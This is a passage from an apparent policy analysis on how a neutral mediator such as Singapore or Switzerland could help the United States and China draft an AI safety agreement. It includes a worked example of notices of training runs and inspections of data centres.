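| Unofficial scientists | Probably, if deniable | Strong | Good for ideas, but no access to state secrets | Proposals that neither side has to own |

### Singapore and Switzerland

Singapore made two proposals in autumn 2026. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that it was too late to ask for a safety pause and proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety instead (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A month later, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, so that countries and companies could learn from each other's failures (AsiaOne,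 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*).

The convention would be an awkward starting point for a mediator, because Washington objects to global governance of AI. The reporting scheme is much closer to the incident channel that Washington and Beijing have already accepted. Singapore also has relevant experience. Koh presided over the end of the law of the sea talks, Singapore hosted Trump's 2018 meeting with the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, and American and Chinese scientists helped write the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research.

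Switzerland will host an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who used to run the CERN laboratory, will organise it with a budget of nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss government wants companies and campaigners to take part in governing AI, and the minister Albert Rösti argued for this at a UN meeting in July, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). A large public summit is a bad place for secret bargaining, although American and Chinese diplomats could meet quietly on its sidelines.

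A good venue isn't enough, since the failed US-China talks of 2024 also took place in Geneva. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw them as one pillar of the wider relationship, somewhat like earlier climate talks, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing AI risks. A host allowed to compare the two agendas beforehand might have noticed the mismatch. The comparison would have required no technical knowledge and very little trust.

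### Middle powers

In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) wants European countries, Australia, Canada and Japan to build AI safety institutions because the United States and China will not. Capri, who teaches at the National University of Singapore, puts the two countries' combined share of global AI investment in 2025 at more than 70 per cent. He admits that most of the middle powers depend heavily on American technology companies and advises them to work with Silicon Valley before they approach Beijing. This advice may be realistic, but a coalition that followed it would look to China like part of the American side.

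Middle powers have been better at starting discussions than at getting the United States and China to commit themselves. In November 2023 Britain persuaded both to sign the Bletchley Declaration, which called for international cooperation on AI risks but set no limits. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026), by the centre's head, Thomas Greminger, cites the consultations on military AI led by the Netherlands and South Korea. Those consultations led to a summit in Spain in February 2026, but neither the United States nor China endorsed its declaration.

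Britain's AI Security Institute probably has more experience of testing frontier models than any other public body outside the United States and China. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, so Chinese officials would be unlikely to show the institute anything they wanted to hide from Washington. If Kydd's argument about bias is right, they would also doubt its warnings about which terms the Americans would refuse.

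### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews evidence, which governments, companies and researchers discuss at the Dialogue. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) notes that the Dialogue meets for two days a year, received no new money from the UN's regular budget and is not a place for negotiating.

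Camelli and de Mooij want the UN to lead because every country belongs to it. By their count, 118 countries take no part in the other international initiatives on AI governance. They propose that the Dialogue work towards a single "roadmap" with annexes, including a common framework for testing frontier models. This would give smaller countries more influence over the rules, but it would not help two rivals trade concessions in private.

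The American government also voted against appointing the panel's 40 members in February 2026, and only Paraguay joined it. Stan reported that the US has asked the G20 not to govern AI either. Because China prefers the UN, a UN mediator would start with Chinese support and American suspicion. American and Chinese negotiators could still borrow definitions from the panel's reports without giving the panel a role.

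### A team of scientists

Unofficial groups such as the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University already have the contacts a mediator would need. Some scientists prefer public appeals. In July 2026 an assembly of Nobel laureates hosted by the Vatican issued a "Rome Declaration" on disarming AI.

A drafting team would have to work more like the Pugwash scientists who suggested sealed seismic stations in 1962. It would show its text to officials privately, let them disown it and not reveal who objected to what. Its scientists would know a lot about training models but little about what their governments can detect or would accept. The Chinese members, many of them at state universities, could not stray far from official policy.

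These weaknesses suggest dividing the work. A few scientists from both countries could write the first draft, and a Singaporean or Swiss diplomat could take it to the two governments and record their objections. The scientists could then write without having to judge what Beijing or the US Senate might tolerate, and the diplomat would not need to be an expert on chips.

### The case against a mediator

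Washington and Beijing can talk to each other directly, and both have said they want to. In May the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two leading AI powers needed to work together on governing the technology, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed on the incident channel without a mediator. After the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans. He called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

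Bessent's description was inconsistent. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The broader version might cover a missile-defence system that fires by itself, while the narrower one probably would not. China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) pointed out. So the two presidents could talk without help, but they would have had to choose between the two versions to produce a shared text.

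Neutral hosts also have their own interests to protect. Camelli and de Mooij cite an estimate that American and Chinese companies run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI. Singapore needs American chips and Chinese trade. *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (Yew, 2026) reports that Wong wants companies to be free to test and use both countries' technology there. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) reports that both powers are competing for AI partnerships in Southeast Asia. That competition gives them ways to reward a helpful host or punish an unhelpful one. Switzerland has faced such pressure too. In August 2025 the United States put a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods, then lowered it to 15 per cent after a deal that November.

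Singapore could still carry a message or keep a draft despite this dependence. But a Singaporean drafter might be reluctant to tell either power that its demands were unreasonable, or to declare that the talks had failed.

In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis argues that every added participant makes agreement harder and that the UN is the wrong place to begin. He thinks calls for an international agreement are premature, because nobody understands AI well enough to set thresholds that will last. He would amend existing treaties, such as the ban on biological weapons. His claim that China seems unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously now looks out of date. His point about the number of participants still holds, but it applies less to a mediator, who has no veto, than to another government whose consent is needed.

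### The case for informal diplomacy

Ebner, Jamal and colleagues make the opposite case in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a July 2026 report from the Geneva Graduate Institute. They surveyed and interviewed experts about informal diplomacy, meaning loosely organised talks that include researchers, companies and campaigners as well as governments. They see it as a bridge to binding rules, not a replacement for them. The experts thought cooperation was most feasible on training officials, reporting incidents and agreeing on categories of risk, since none of these requires a country to reveal sensitive details.

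The report's main case study is Latin America, where the difficulty is often a lack of money, expertise and regional institutions. The United States and China have plenty of experts, but each fears giving the other an advantage. The findings are therefore little help in judging whether informal talks could produce a limit on training, but they are more useful for planning the preparatory work. Before the September session, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quoted Triolo as expecting officials to try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. An informal group could prepare those definitions between official meetings.

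Such a group could also preserve work when governments change. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that neither the 2024 channel nor the State Department post responsible for it survived the change of American administration. A draft held by a host government or a university would still exist after an election.

### An illustration: notices and a few inspections

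In an invented example, a team of scientists drafts an agreement under which the United States and China would tell each other about large training runs and let each other's inspectors into a few data centres. A Singaporean diplomat keeps the text and collects criticism.

The scientists start with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP because several governments already use a similar number. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds figures near it in South Korean rules and a Chinese standards framework, and a comparable aim in a discussion draft before the US Congress. These are national rules for a country's own developers, so they do not show that either government would report training runs to a rival.

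| | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Size of run | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above a quarter of the country's largest run in the previous year |
| Place | On the country's territory | Anywhere, if one of the country's companies is responsible |
| Timing | 30 days before the run starts | Within seven days after it starts |
| Content | Site, dates, total compute, number and type of chips | Site, dates and total compute |
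| Recipient | A small office in Singapore | The other government, through the incident channel |
| Inspections | Three a year in each country, with chip counts | Two a year in each country, limited to power and cooling equipment |

The criticisms below are inferences from what the two governments have said on related subjects. American officials would probably object first to the advance notice, because it looks like asking China's permission. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but it rejects mandatory licensing or advance clearance. The second draft therefore delays the notice until training has begun, which loses little warning time. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 50,000 H100 chips would take about 58 days at the usual efficiency, so a notice on the seventh day would still come about seven weeks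 before training ended.

They would also dislike the fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a Chinese company could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, without ever having to report it. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China always proposed thresholds that covered American arms but not its own, so American negotiators might suspect a trick even if a neutral scientist had chosen the number.

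The second draft ties the threshold to each country's own largest run. If that was 10²⁷ FLOP in the United States and 2 × 10²⁶ in China, the Americans would report runs above 2.5 × 10²⁶ and the Chinese would report runs above 5 × 10²⁵. A government would not want to understate its largest run, because that would lower its threshold, but it might be tempted to overstate it. China could complain that it had to report smaller runs than the Americans did, but it would learn about more American runs than if both countries used a very high threshold.

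Two other changes address American concerns. The new draft's notices cover Chinese training abroad, which Washington would want because in November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The draft also drops the office in Singapore, because the White House might see it as the beginning of global governance.

China would probably object most to listing its chips. The list would show American officials which restricted chips Chinese companies had obtained, and perhaps help them find the suppliers. The second draft leaves the list out of the notices and keeps inspectors away from the machines. Because China prefers the UN, the draft also allows either government to tell the UN how many notices it has sent, though the United States would not have to. Each side could also keep its own name for the technology, as both did in September.

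But the drafter has now weakened the inspections. Newer chips can do several times as much computation with the same electricity, so inspectors who saw only the power equipment could estimate the site's computing power only within a broad range. If the United States refuses any deal without chip counts, and China refuses chip counts for as long as the United States restricts Chinese chip purchases, no wording can satisfy both. The drafter could write that inspectors "may request" information about chips, but the two sides would read the clause differently, as happened with the invitation clause of 1962.

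Better drafting can't solve this problem. The United States could promise not to use inspections to enforce its export controls, but China would have little reason to believe that American officials would ignore what they learned. Relaxing the controls would remove the difficulty, but Bessent insisted after Shenzhen that the proper restrictions would stay in place. Engineers might instead build a device that confirms the size of a run without identifying the chips. Until the United States relaxes the controls or engineers build such a device, the drafter could ask whether both sides would prefer notices alone to no agreement, and suggest a trial inspection at one civilian site in each country.

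### Two states or many

Notices of training runs could begin with just the United States and China, since their companies train most frontier models. A larger group would add vetoes but few runs to report. Lewis expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to ask for a place. Russia could weaken an AI text, as it reportedly weakened the November mandate on autonomous weapons.

An agreement that allowed inspections would have to include more states sooner. If a Chinese company trained a model in Malaysia, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not let American inspectors in. Malaysia would have to consent, and it might want something in return. A limit on the supply of chips would also depend on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, where companies make many of the most advanced chips or the equipment for producing them.

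The 1963 test ban treaty suggests that a few governments could draft an agreement and then invite others to join. Three governments wrote the treaty, and more than 100 others soon signed it. But France and China had no part in the drafting and refused to join, and China tested its first atomic bomb in the atmosphere the following year. A small group can finish a text faster, but it may leave out a country that soon becomes important to the agreement.

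The consent of other states is also a problem. After Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, Wong warned that the world was too complex for three powers to run. Singapore might be willing to keep a draft for the United States and China if other governments could comment on it and join later, but less willing to help them write rules for everyone else. Before the text became final, the drafter could show it to the states that host data centres or make chips, without giving them a veto over the parts that bind only the United States and China.

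### Technical advice from companies

Negotiators would need the companies' help with even this simple text. For example, they would have to know how early a developer can predict the size of a training run, and whether later stages should count towards the total. If later stages did not count, a developer could stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

People who study AI governance disagree about how much standing companies should have in negotiations. Camelli and de Mooij want them to be active participants. Lewis warns that treating them as the equals of states would turn a negotiation into a seminar. The experts whom Ebner and colleagues consulted trusted companies less than any other group, mainly because of their profit motive and secrecy, but recognised that companies have some knowledge that no one else has. Ebner and colleagues recommend consulting the people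 who build models rather than the companies' policy staff.

The drafter could send the same written questions to engineers at several American and Chinese companies and ask each to reply separately. If four developers said they could estimate the size of a training run a month ahead and one said this was impossible, the drafter would know whom to question further. Separate replies would also reduce the risk that rivals would coordinate their training plans, which could violate American competition law. Each government would probably want to read its own companies' answers before they were sent abroad, so the drafter should expect the answers about chips to be the most cautious.
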